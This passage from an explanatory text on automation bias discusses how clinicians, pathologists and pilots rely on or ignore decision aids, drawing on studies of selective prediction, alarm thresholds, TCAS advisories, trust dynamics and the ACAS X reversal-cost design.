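The two parts of the nudge should work differently. A reminder that never changes can only make operators more or less willing to accept advice in general, which in signal detection terms shifts their threshold. A signal that changes from case to case can also raise their sensitivity, because it carries information about which advice is wrong. If so, most of the benefit should come from the light. The trial can't confirm this because physicians got either both parts of the nudge or neither.

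The light depends on ratings from three models. Averaging them helps when one model is overconfident, but not when all three make the same mistake, and one of the three had also written the advice. The light may also work less well in a hospital than it did in the trial. Other models may easily detect an error that someone inserts into otherwise sound advice, but miss a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, because they were trained on similar material. The physician would then see orange or green beside wrong advice, which could be worse than no light. Before relying on such a signal, a designer should collect the aid's own past mistakes and check how many would have turned the light red.

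A red light can also cause disuse. If the usual accuracy is 80 percent, a recommendation rated 75 percent gets a red light. If that rating is well calibrated, a physician who rejects such recommendations will discard three right ones for every wrong one. Red should mean "check this", and the operator needs time to check.

Half of the trial's recommendations were wrong, so doubting them helped far more than it would in ordinary work. In an invented example, if the nudge raised scores by 18 points when the advice was wrong and lowered them by 3 points when it was right, the average gain in the trial's mix of cases would be 7.5 points, close to the actual result. If only one recommendation in ten were wrong, the same nudge would lower the average score by 0.9 points. The actual nudge may not have lowered scores at all when the advice was right, but an average over the six cases can't show whether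 it would help in a particular hospital. That requires separate scores for right and wrong advice, weighted by how often each occurs there.

Newer versions of all three rating models have since come out. Anyone who switches to them has to set the thresholds again, because a new model changes both the usual accuracy and the confidence ratings.

### Withholding doubtful advice

If the aid can detect that a recommendation is doubtful, it could withhold the recommendation instead of showing a red light. Engineers call this selective prediction. Operators can't follow wrong advice they never see, and in principle they fall back on their own judgement. Most evaluations assume that they do. Researchers take decisions that people made without an aid, substitute them wherever the aid would have abstained, and calculate how well the operator and aid would have done together.

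In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians judged written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which causes dangerous shortness of breath. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) are common causes, and a patient may have any combination of them. Each has its own treatment, so for every case the clinicians decided separately whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

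Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI scored the likelihood of each disease from 0 to 100. Jabbour and colleagues had trained it for this one task on chest X-rays, laboratory results, vital signs and demographic data. In half of the six cases, at least one of its predictions was potentially harmful. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones.

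The results for the decisions where the AI's prediction was potentially harmful were as follows.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When clinicians saw wrong predictions, they gave more unneeded treatment and missed more needed treatment. Withholding those predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its original level, but clinicians missed needed treatment just as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. Overall accuracy remained 7 points lower than without AI. That difference was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in acute respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may do more harm than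 giving an unneeded one, in which case the remedy removed the less serious error.

They offer two possible reasons. One is that clinicians took a missing prediction to mean that the AI had found nothing wrong. This would be a natural mistake, because that is what silence means with most warning systems. A pilot who hears nothing from TCAS, for example, assumes that there is no conflict. The clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they did this only once, before the first case with AI, and may have forgotten it several cases later. The other is that the displayed predictions drew attention away from the missing one. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily as the explanation.

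The experiment did not test either reason, and its results don't fit the first very well. If clinicians read silence as "no disease", they should treat fewer patients of every kind, including those who don't need treatment. But the rate of unneeded treatment stayed at about 40 percent, as it was without AI. In a rough signal detection analysis, sensitivity fell from about 0.75 without AI to about 0.43 with predictions withheld, while the threshold moved only slightly towards not treating. The clinicians seem to have become worse at telling who needed treatment, which fits distraction at least as well. But the estimates are imprecise (the interval for unneeded treatments without AI runs from 18 to 67 percent), so they don't rule out the first explanation.

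The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If clinicians misread a missing prediction, better wording or training should help. One result weakly supports this. Among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points compared with no AI, but among those who had used one they rose by only 2. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with such tools may not be the cause. If the displayed predictions distract clinicians from the missing one, it would be better to withhold all the predictions for a doubtful case, or to have the clinician assess the disease with no prediction before seeing the scores for the others. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none, and withholding it reduced the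 harm from wrong predictions.

A real system would also withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with some correct ones, which made up 11 percent of those withheld. A hospital's software would have no known diagnosis to check against, so it would have to select predictions by their confidence scores. Suppose an aid is wrong in 100 of 1,000 predictions and withholds the 100 with the lowest scores. If 40 of those are wrong, operators lose 60 correct predictions and still see 60 wrong ones. Operators may trust these remaining errors more because they have higher confidence scores and the software appears to have already removed the doubtful cases.

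Because the researchers chose what to hide, how clinicians reacted when they saw no advice probably depends little on how good this AI was. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, and its confidence estimates might be more accurate, but clinicians would still have to interpret the absence of advice.

### Showing information instead of a recommendation

An aid can gather information, interpret it, recommend an action or carry the action out. Researchers use "degree of automation" to mean the share of this work that the aid does. The degree rises when the aid takes on a later step, or does more of a step without needing the operator's approval. TCAS has two degrees of automation, since its traffic advisory gives information and its resolution advisory recommends an action. An autopilot that flew the manoeuvre itself would have a higher degree.

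*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled the results of fewer than twenty experiments that had compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, performance improved while the automation worked, but fell further when it failed and the operator had to take over. The losses were most likely when the aid chose the action rather than only interpreting information. Individual experiments varied a good deal around these trends.

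Operators of a more automated system do less of the work themselves, so they tend to stop monitoring the system and lose track of the situation. Over months they may lose the skill to do the job by hand. The more reliable the system, the less they expect it to fail, which makes a failure harder to notice. When the system gives them only information instead of advice, operators have to form their own judgement and are better able to notice that something doesn't fit.

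Another reason to stop short of a recommendation is that it depends not only on the diagnosis but also on how bad it would be to treat a healthy patient or leave a sick one untreated. The aid's designers made that judgment when they built it, and the physician or the patient may disagree. If the aid shows a 30 percent chance of cancer and leaves the choice about surgery to them, they can weigh the harms themselves. If it shows only "operate", they can't tell whether the estimated chance of cancer was high or the designers considered a missed cancer very harmful.

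Giving operators information without recommendations makes their routine work worse. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss with 250 physicians in China. Each physician wrote treatment strategies for nine difficult cases: three without help, three with reference material, and three with strategies drafted by MedGPT Clinical Explorer, an AI system that drew on the same knowledge base. The score, out of 100, measured how fully a strategy met requirements that senior physicians had set for the case. It averaged 53.4 without help, 61.1 with reference material and 66.3 with the AI's drafts. Reference material alone therefore gave about three-fifths of the benefit, and the average score was 5.2 points lower than with the drafts.

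Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, a medical technology company, and the score may favour the drafts, since it rewards mentioning the right options and conditions, which physicians can copy from a draft. The study also compared the two kinds of help without seeding any errors, so it doesn't measure how much a bad draft would mislead physicians, which also affects whether drafts help overall. Suppose one draft in ten were seriously wrong, and the other nine raised the score by an average of 5.2 points compared with the reference material. The wrong draft would then have to lower the score by about 47 points before physicians did better on average without drafts. That is a large drop, but one dangerous treatment plan can do more harm than nine slightly incomplete ones, and the score doesn't measure harm.

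Even a single number can act as a recommendation. In the pathology experiment described earlier, the AI gave an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Rosbach and colleagues found that this number influenced the experts' final estimates almost as much as the estimates they had made on their own two weeks before. A simple measure of this influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

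The weight an expert gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research finding that people typically give other people's advice a weight of about 0.3. Family doctors estimating cancer risk with an AI's help gave its advice a weight of 0.54.

Giving advice a weight of a half is reasonable if the two estimates are independent and equally good. But bad advice can then mislead an expert who only partly accepts it. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30 percent of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the true figure is 28 percent and the AI's estimate is 10 percent. Weighting the two estimates equally, the pathologist settles on 20 percent. The threshold for direct DNA sequencing is 25 percent, so the sample wrongly appears unsuitable for the test. Overestimating is often worse, because the laboratory may test a sample that has too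 few tumour cells and miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

The experts judged half of the images under a time limit, and on those they anchored more strongly on the AI's estimates. They did not abandon correct answers for wrong advice more often under the limit, but when they did, their errors were larger. Experts who were more experienced, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident with the AI's help relied on it more, so confidence after seeing the advice is not evidence that somebody has checked it.

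The AI in this experiment was a cell detector called FCOS, published in 2019 and built on ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network from 2016. Rosbach and colleagues trained it on breast cancer images, then used it on those and others from different collections, including images of bowel cancer. It was highly accurate on about half of the study's images and made substantial errors on the rest. Newer alternatives to both designs would probably make fewer errors, but better accuracy alone would not stop experts from anchoring on the errors that remain.

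This kind of software could easily be used at a lower degree of automation, because it calculates the percentage by marking individual cells as tumour or normal. The screen could show the marked cells and leave out the number. The pathologist could then see that the software had wrongly marked a cluster of inflamed cells as tumour, which a figure of 40 percent would hide. Rosbach and colleagues did not compare the two displays, so it is unknown whether leaving out the number would reduce anchoring. Examining the marked cells would probably take longer, as exploring the evidence did in Benk and Miller's word task. A laboratory considering the change should test it at the pace its pathologists work, since a display that works well without a time limit may leave them guessing when they are hurried.

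## Getting operators to use good advice

Operators who ignore an aid may be making a sensible choice. For example, only about 9 percent of alerts from the alarm described earlier signal a real emergency, so training people to trust it would mostly create needless work. When operators ignore an aid, its designer should first find out whether the alerts warrant more attention.

### When ignoring an alert makes sense

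How often an alert is right depends on the share of cases that are emergencies (p), the hit rate (H) and the false alarm rate (F):

share of alerts that are right = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. With one emergency per thousand cases, the odds of an emergency before the alert are 1 to 999. The alert multiplies these odds by H/F, which is 99 percent divided by 1 percent, or 99. The odds become 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10, so operators who act on every alert act needlessly about ten times for each real emergency. Acting on every alert is worthwhile if missing an emergency causes more than ten times as much harm as acting needlessly. Missing one nearly always does when acting means walking over to look at a patient, but perhaps not when acting means shutting down a chemical plant.

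Operators also notice the alarm mostly when it is least reliable. It is right in 99 percent of all cases, but in nearly all of those nothing is wrong and the alarm stays silent, so nobody notices that it was right.

Alerts from the same alarm would be right half the time in a unit where one case in a hundred is an emergency. Moving the alarm from intensive care to an ordinary ward, where emergencies are rarer, may therefore lead staff to ignore a once useful alarm, even though the alarm itself is unchanged.

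### Moving the threshold

The simplest remedy is to require more evidence before the alarm goes off. The comparison below shows two alarm settings over 100,000 cases, 100 of them emergencies.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 99 | 95 |
| Emergencies missed | 1 | 5 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 9% | 49% |

The strict setting avoids 899 false alarms but misses four more emergencies, which is about 225 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. If operators acted on every alert, the strict setting would be better only where a miss is less than 225 times as harmful as a false alarm. Where a miss can kill someone and a false alarm takes a minute to deal with, this favors the sensitive setting.

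But operators don't act on every alert. Suppose they act on 70 percent of alerts at the sensitive setting and 95 percent at the strict one, and can't tell real alerts from false ones. They respond to 69 emergencies at the sensitive setting and 90 at the strict one. They would respond to more emergencies at the sensitive setting only if they acted on more than 91 percent of its alerts. These response rates are invented, but a designer can measure the real ones. If operators check alerts and mostly dismiss the false ones, the sensitive setting does better than this calculation suggests.

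A higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that a new threshold has worked. If operators acted on 95 percent of alerts at the sensitive setting and 98 percent at the strict one, the number of emergencies they responded to would still fall from 94 to 93. The designer should therefore count all the emergencies that received a timely response, including those the alarm missed.

The count must also continue for long enough. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, divide an aid's effect at any given time into its effect on a first-time user and the change caused by earlier use. If a new alert raises the share of emergencies treated in time by 10 percentage points at first, and habituation later takes away 8, the lasting benefit is 2 points. A short trial can therefore miss alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts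 as they see more of them. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes caused by earlier use.

### Sorting 36,689 TCAS advisories by cause

Before changing a threshold, it helps to know which situations produce the unwanted alerts. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, studied this question for TCAS after some aviation organisations had asked for fewer advisories. They used 36,689 resolution advisories that ground radars recorded around Boston, Philadelphia, New York, Dallas and Southern California in 2008 and 2009. A program sorted the advisories by whether the aircraft were flying level or levelling off, and by how far apart in height they were at their closest.

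| Situation | Share of advisories |
|---|---|
| Both aircraft level, 500 feet apart | 51% |
| One or both levelling off, 500 feet apart | 15% |
| One or both levelling off, 1,000 feet apart | 7% |
| Everything else | 27% |

The first two rows come from a conflict between American air traffic control's separation rules and TCAS's alert thresholds. Controllers keep flights under instrument rules, such as airliners, 500 feet vertically from flights under visual rules, such as many small private planes. TCAS treats any aircraft within 600 feet vertically as a possible threat, or within 700 feet at higher altitudes. Two correctly separated aircraft can therefore trigger an advisory if they pass close enough horizontally.

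The advisories in the third row have a different cause. When an airliner is about to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft, TCAS has no information about the planned level-off, so it predicts a conflict as if the climb would continue. These advisories clustered at particular points near Los Angeles and Dallas where arriving and departing routes meet. Changing the routes, or having crews climb and descend more gently near those points, might prevent them without any change to TCAS. Above 18,000 feet, where visual flights aren't allowed, level-offs accounted for 71 percent of advisories and the 500-foot rule for none, so a remedy aimed at that rule wouldn't reduce advisories there.

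Calling 73 percent of the advisories nuisance alerts would be misleading. Most of them would meet the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition of an unnecessary advisory, one given when there was no risk of collision, but TCAS was designed to issue advisories at 500 feet because crews have little time to react if one aircraft suddenly climbs or descends. In 90 percent of the encounters between level aircraft 500 feet apart, the crew heard only "monitor vertical speed", which means to carry on as before. Only about 15 percent of the advisories linked to normal 500- or 1,000-foot spacing told a crew to climb or descend. Olszta and Olson conclude that most of these advisories should add little to crews' workload, and warn that removing them could make flying less safe.

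Olszta and Olson's sorting of the advisories is more convincing than their conclusion about workload, which they infer from what the advisories require crews to do. Radar data can't show whether crews found the advisories distracting or took later ones less seriously. Some of the advisories Olszta and Olson class as undemanding were "adjust vertical speed", the instruction that European crews often followed in the wrong direction. The data also leave out encounters in which TCAS issued no advisory, so they don't give a false alarm rate or a miss rate, and they can't show whether fewer advisories would lead to fewer collisions.

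### Filtering out harmless situations

Designers can program an aid not to alert in situations they know to be harmless. A TCAS filter for level aircraft 500 feet apart would remove up to half of the advisories in Olszta and Olson's data without changing the alert threshold in other situations. A stricter threshold would also suppress alerts in dangerous situations.

But a harmless situation can become dangerous. An aircraft that begins descending at 1,500 feet per minute loses 500 feet in 20 seconds. Most of the other aircraft in the data reported their height in steps of 100 feet, so up to 4 seconds could pass before the height reported to TCAS changed. TCAS allows another 5 seconds for the pilot to respond, which could leave about 11 seconds for the manoeuvre.

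Replaying recorded traffic would make such a filter look almost perfect, because the other aircraft stayed level in nearly all recorded cases, so the designer needs to simulate cases in which it climbs or descends. A hospital that wants to silence drug interaction alerts for patients who have taken both drugs safely for years should likewise test what happens when a patient's dose rises or their kidneys begin to fail.

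Better data can reduce false alarms without this risk. Olszta and Olson suspect that coarse height reports caused some of the unnecessary instructions to climb or descend, and that better tracking could prevent them. ACAS X, the designated successor to TCAS, is also meant to raise fewer unnecessary alerts.

### Stating how likely the danger is

A designer could use both alarm settings instead of choosing one. Cases that pass the strict threshold would raise a "probable emergency" alert, and those that pass only the sensitive one would raise a "possible emergency" alert. Operators would then know which alerts to treat as urgent.

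The "probable" alerts would be right 49 percent of the time, as before. The lower-grade "possible" alerts would include the other 4 emergencies that the sensitive setting catches, along with 899 false alarms, so only about one in 226 would be right. Staff would soon ignore them, with good reason. They might still be useful as a list that somebody reviews once an hour, but the designer shouldn't count those four emergencies as caught unless the review happens in time.

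Operators also act on the stated likelihood, so it has to be accurate. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, even a wrong one, when it came with high confidence. They were more likely to reject correct recommendations when the stated confidence was low or didn't match the AI's accuracy. A graded alert can therefore cause both misuse and disuse if its grades are wrong. Before releasing one, the designer should check that alerts marked "80 percent" are right about 80 percent of the time, and repeat the check wherever emergencies are more or less common than in the original data.

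### What one mistake does to trust

A few mistakes may make people less willing to use an aid, even when it is usually right. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured how people's trust changed as they used an aid. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then did 40 trials in which they tried to say which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, they chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

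| Participant's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A mistake by the aid lowered trust about three times as much as a correct recommendation raised it. Yang and colleagues link this to earlier findings that people lose trust in a machine faster than they gain it.

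Tracking the aid's average accuracy would also produce an imbalance, so the one seen here may not reflect prejudice against the aid. If an aid has been right in 75 of 100 cases, one more success raises its average by 0.25 percentage points, while one more mistake lowers it by 0.74 points, also three times as much. For an aid that has been right 90 percent of the time, a mistake moves the average nine times as much as a success. Trust ratings aren't estimates of accuracy, so the comparison is loose, but the participants' reaction to mistakes was not obviously excessive.

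The effect of the outcome is harder to defend, because the aid made the same mistake either way. When participants had been right at first, their trust in the aid fell by 5.0 points if they followed its wrong advice and by 3.7 if they didn't. Operators may therefore lose more trust in an aid after a mistake that leads to an accident than after an identical mistake that a colleague happens to catch. Anyone investigating a sudden rise in disuse should check whether the aid has become less accurate or has just had one memorable failure.

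The experiment lasted about half an hour, and participants learned the right answer each time. A radiologist, by contrast, may wait weeks for a biopsy result, or never hear about a healthy patient again, so their trust may depend on a few striking cases. The task was also a simple memory test, and trust ratings predict reliance poorly.

### Letting operators adjust the advice

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than a human. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) found that people were especially reluctant to use an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it perform. According to the abstract of Dietvorst's doctoral thesis (reproduced on the page *Overcoming algorithm aversion (by making it protean)*), this was true even when they had seen it outperform a human, because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than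 in a person who makes the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, dispute that people generally distrust algorithms. They argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and point to how widely people already rely on algorithms in everyday services. Both views may be right, since aversion to an algorithm is strongest in people who have watched it make mistakes. Operators who welcome an aid at first may therefore stop using it once they see it make an error.

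One remedy is to let operators change the advice slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) describes experiments in which participants, who were paid for accuracy, chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. The paper also reports that they performed better as a result, and that they still preferred the adjustable algorithm when their changes were severely restricted.

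Letting operators adjust the advice could suit an aid that recommends a dose, a risk estimate or a place in a landing sequence. It would not suit a resolution advisory, because a pilot who adjusts "climb" may undo the coordination with the other aircraft. A tight limit on adjustments can also keep operators from correcting a large error. If doctors can change a recommended dose by only 10 percent, they can't correct one that is ten times too high. They need a separate way to reject the dose, and the designer should check that they still use that option.

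### Showing the aid's record

Operators judge an aid by the cases they remember, which may be few and unusual. A record of many cases would show them how little a single mistake changes the aid's overall accuracy. One more mistake lowers accuracy from 85 to 81 percent if the record covers 20 recommendations, but makes almost no difference if it covers 2,000.

An experiment on military advice gives some idea of whether people would use such a record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some read that the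 adviser had been tested extensively, and others that it was still being tested.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it wasn't. For the public, the figures were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. A summary table in the paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact percentages. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group, so the experiment provides little evidence that people distrust AI advisers more than human ones.

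The cadets paid attention to the adviser's reputation, but this didn't necessarily improve their decisions, because Kahn and colleagues randomised whether the advice was right and the "well tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. A supplier's empty assurance might have influenced them as much as a real record. A useful display would give the number of recent cases of the same kind and how many the aid got right, with separate figures for alerts and silences. This might not be enough, because people in Dietvorst's experiments avoided an algorithm even after seeing it beat a human.

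### Is disuse more common than misuse?

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) argue in *Calibrating Reliance* that disuse is more common and more harmful than misuse when an AI gives a second opinion, although much medical research treats misuse as the main danger. They combined six simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart recordings and endoscopy videos. Each participant recorded a diagnosis, saw the opinion of a simulated AI that was right about 80 percent of the time, and then gave a final diagnosis.

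The AI contradicted participants' first diagnosis in 27 percent of cases, and participants kept their own diagnosis in 72 percent of those disagreements. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept the wrong diagnosis nearly twice as often as they corrected it. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right diagnosis about five times as often as they gave it up. Berger and colleagues found similar proportions in their ten datasets.

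The spinal X-ray study was an exception. Its participants corrected their mistakes much more often than they kept them, and stuck to their own diagnosis in 56 percent of disagreements, compared with 87 percent among the radiologists reading knee scans. But the study had only seven participants and twelve images, so it is weak evidence about X-rays in general.

Cabitza and colleagues also report an "appropriate reliance" score of 0.28, which Bjelogrlic and colleagues describe as well below chance, but that description makes the clinicians sound worse than they were. When the clinician and the AI agree on the right diagnosis, the score counts a success only if the clinician becomes more confident. Clinicians who settled every disagreement correctly but never changed their confidence would therefore have scored only about 0.27. The number of wrong diagnoses that clinicians kept is much better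 evidence of disuse.

The medical trials that stress misuse differ from these simulations in two ways, the first being how often the advice is wrong. To study misuse, researchers insert many errors into the advice, as Jabbour and colleagues and Qazi and colleagues did in about half of their cases. In Berger and colleagues' data, people who disagreed with the advice switched to it 34 percent of the time when it was right and resisted it 80 percent of the time when it was wrong. If operators responded the same way, were right 85 percent of the time alone, and made mistakes unrelated to the aid's, 1,000 yes-or-no decisions would turn out as follows.

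| | Aid wrong in 20% of cases | Aid wrong in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Operator keeps a wrong answer despite right advice | 79 | 50 |
| Operator gives up a right answer for wrong advice | 34 | 85 |

The operators behave identically in both columns, but disuse is the larger problem in one and misuse in the other.

The timing of advice also matters. In the simulations, participants had already committed to a diagnosis when the advice appeared, whereas clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's predictions before deciding anything about the case. Because of anchoring, advice probably carries a greater risk of misuse when it comes before the operator's own judgment, and of disuse when it comes after. To confirm this, a trial would have to compare the two orders using both right and deliberately wrong advice, and none described here has done so.

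Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, found that agreement with the AI reached 81 percent in four medical studies with 330 clinicians, but agreement alone doesn't show that the AI changed anyone's mind. It is also unclear whether results from simulations carry over to hospitals. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that second-opinion systems often fail to save time or improve accuracy outside the laboratory, and that research focused on reliance overlooks other ways AI could help clinicians.

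The balance also depends on the person. In the aircraft experiment, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed the AI's wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. They suggest that military and AI training may explain the difference. But the public had taken the survey three years earlier, and the cadets were better at the task to begin with. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly. The public identified only 52 percent, about the same as guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

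Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would mean that the cadets resisted bad advice without any extra disuse of good advice. This figure probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted that answer, but their total for cadets, 516, is almost the number of easy rounds in which cadets should have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected good advice. A valid comparison of disuse in the two groups would include only rounds in which the participant's first answer was wrong and the AI was right.

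## Keeping advice steady without locking in a mistake

Operators may also stop following an aid because its advice keeps changing. A designer can make the advice steadier, but the aid may then keep giving wrong advice for longer, as TCAS did at Überlingen because of the limits on its reversals.

The right method for keeping advice steady depends on when the advice changes. Within a case, it often changes because new data repeatedly move a score above and below a threshold. If it differs between repeated runs on the same data, the cause is randomness in the software. After an update, the aid may give steady advice within each case and still surprise operators who knew the old version.

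### Thresholds, holding times and a cost for changing

Suppose a hospital program scores a patient's risk of deterioration every ten minutes and raises an alert when the score is above 60. The scores are 58, 62, 57, 61, 59, 63, 52, 45 and 38. The alert turns on three times and off three times, although the patient's condition hardly changes during the first hour.

The usual fix is hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for turning the alert on and off. If the alert turns on above 60 and off only below 40, the same scores turn it on once, at 62, and off once, at 38. The gap needs to be wider than the random variation in the score. If an unchanged patient's score can vary by 5 points in either direction, the gap should be more than 10 points. The drawback is that the alert stays on for a while after the patient has improved. Lowering the "off" threshold widens the gap without delaying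 the alert. Raising the "on" threshold would delay it, and at 70 this patient would never have triggered it.

Another method is a minimum display time, which keeps each piece of advice on the screen for a fixed period. TCAS version 7, for example, could not reverse an advisory in the first 9 seconds. A minimum display time is easy to program and explain, but it delays an urgent correction as long as a trivial one. The designer can reduce this danger by applying the minimum to changes in one direction only. A hospital program could change from "wait" to "treat" immediately but keep "treat" on the screen for at least an hour.

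A more flexible method is to set a penalty for changing the advice, so that the aid changes it only when the expected benefit is greater than the penalty. Suppose the benefit of treating rather than waiting equals the score minus 50, so that waiting is better below 50. If the penalty is 10, the aid will switch to "treat" above 60 and back to "wait" below 40. These are the same thresholds as before, but now they depend on how much is at stake. For a patient to whom each point matters five times as much, the aid would switch at 52 and 48.

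### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

The designers of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, put a cost on changing advice. Engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand, including the rules for when to reverse. For ACAS X, they decide how much each kind of outcome should cost, and a computer works out the cheapest advisory for every situation and stores the results in a table. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the underlying model, a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

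- **States.** A state consists of the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are too close horizontally, and the previous advisory.
- **Actions.** These are the advisories the system can issue, including none.
- **Probabilities.** For each state and advisory, the model gives the chances of each possible next state. It allows for random vertical accelerations by the other aircraft and for variation in how quickly the pilot responds.
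- **Costs.** A collision has a large cost. Issuing an advisory, strengthening it and reversing it have smaller ones.

The state has to include the previous advisory because the same instruction can be a continuation or a reversal. "Descend" continues a previous "descend" but reverses a previous "climb". Without the previous advisory, the computer couldn't identify reversals and penalize them.

The computer finds the cheapest advisory for each state by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment when the aircraft would collide. At that moment the cost of every state is known: very high if the aircraft are at the same height, and zero if they are well apart. For each state one step earlier, the computer takes every possible advisory, averages the costs of the states it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the cost of the advisory itself. It keeps the advisory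 with the lowest total, then moves back another step. In symbols:

J(s) = minₐ [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]

J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′. The calculation covers every possible future without listing them all. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that it took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, though the model may need as many as 10 million states. In flight, the system only has to look up the current state in the table once a second.

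### What a reversal cost does

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision. If it holds its current advisory, the risk of collision is 0.004, so the expected penalty is 40. If it reverses the advisory, the risk is 0.001, so the expected penalty is 10 plus the penalty for reversing. The system therefore reverses only if the reversal penalty is below 30. If the reversal penalty is 50, the system holds the advisory, and the risk of collision is 0.003 higher than if it had reversed, or three more collisions in every thousand such encounters.

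In general, the system reverses when

risk if it holds − risk if it reverses > reversal cost / collision cost

With a reversal cost of 50, the right-hand side is 0.005. A designer who chooses 50 therefore accepts up to one extra collision in 200 encounters to avoid reversals, and should be able to explain what harm from reversals would justify that.

One such harm is that pilots may not follow a reversal. Suppose the risk is 0.02 when a pilot fails to follow one. If pilots fail to follow 5 percent of reversals, reversing carries an average risk of about 0.002, which is still lower than the risk of holding. If they fail to follow more than about 16 percent, holding is safer even when the reversal cost is zero. A designer can measure this failure rate in a simulator and include it in the model's probabilities. The reversal cost then has to cover only other harms, such as pilots losing trust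 in later advisories.

The cost of reversing an advisory also affects the first advisory. Suppose the other aircraft is at nearly the same height and is equally likely to end up above or below. An immediate advisory will be in the wrong direction half the time. The risk of collision is 0.001 if the direction is right, and 0.002 if it is wrong and the system has to reverse, so the expected cost of collision is 15. If the system waits three seconds to see which way the other aircraft goes, the risk is 0.002 and the expected cost is 20. Without a reversal cost, the system would alert immediately. A reversal cost of 20, incurred half the time, adds 10 to the expected cost of alerting immediately and brings it to 25, so the system waits. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe the same behaviour in a simplified version of ACAS X, and say that it surprised many people who had worked for years on TCAS,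 which has no such delay.

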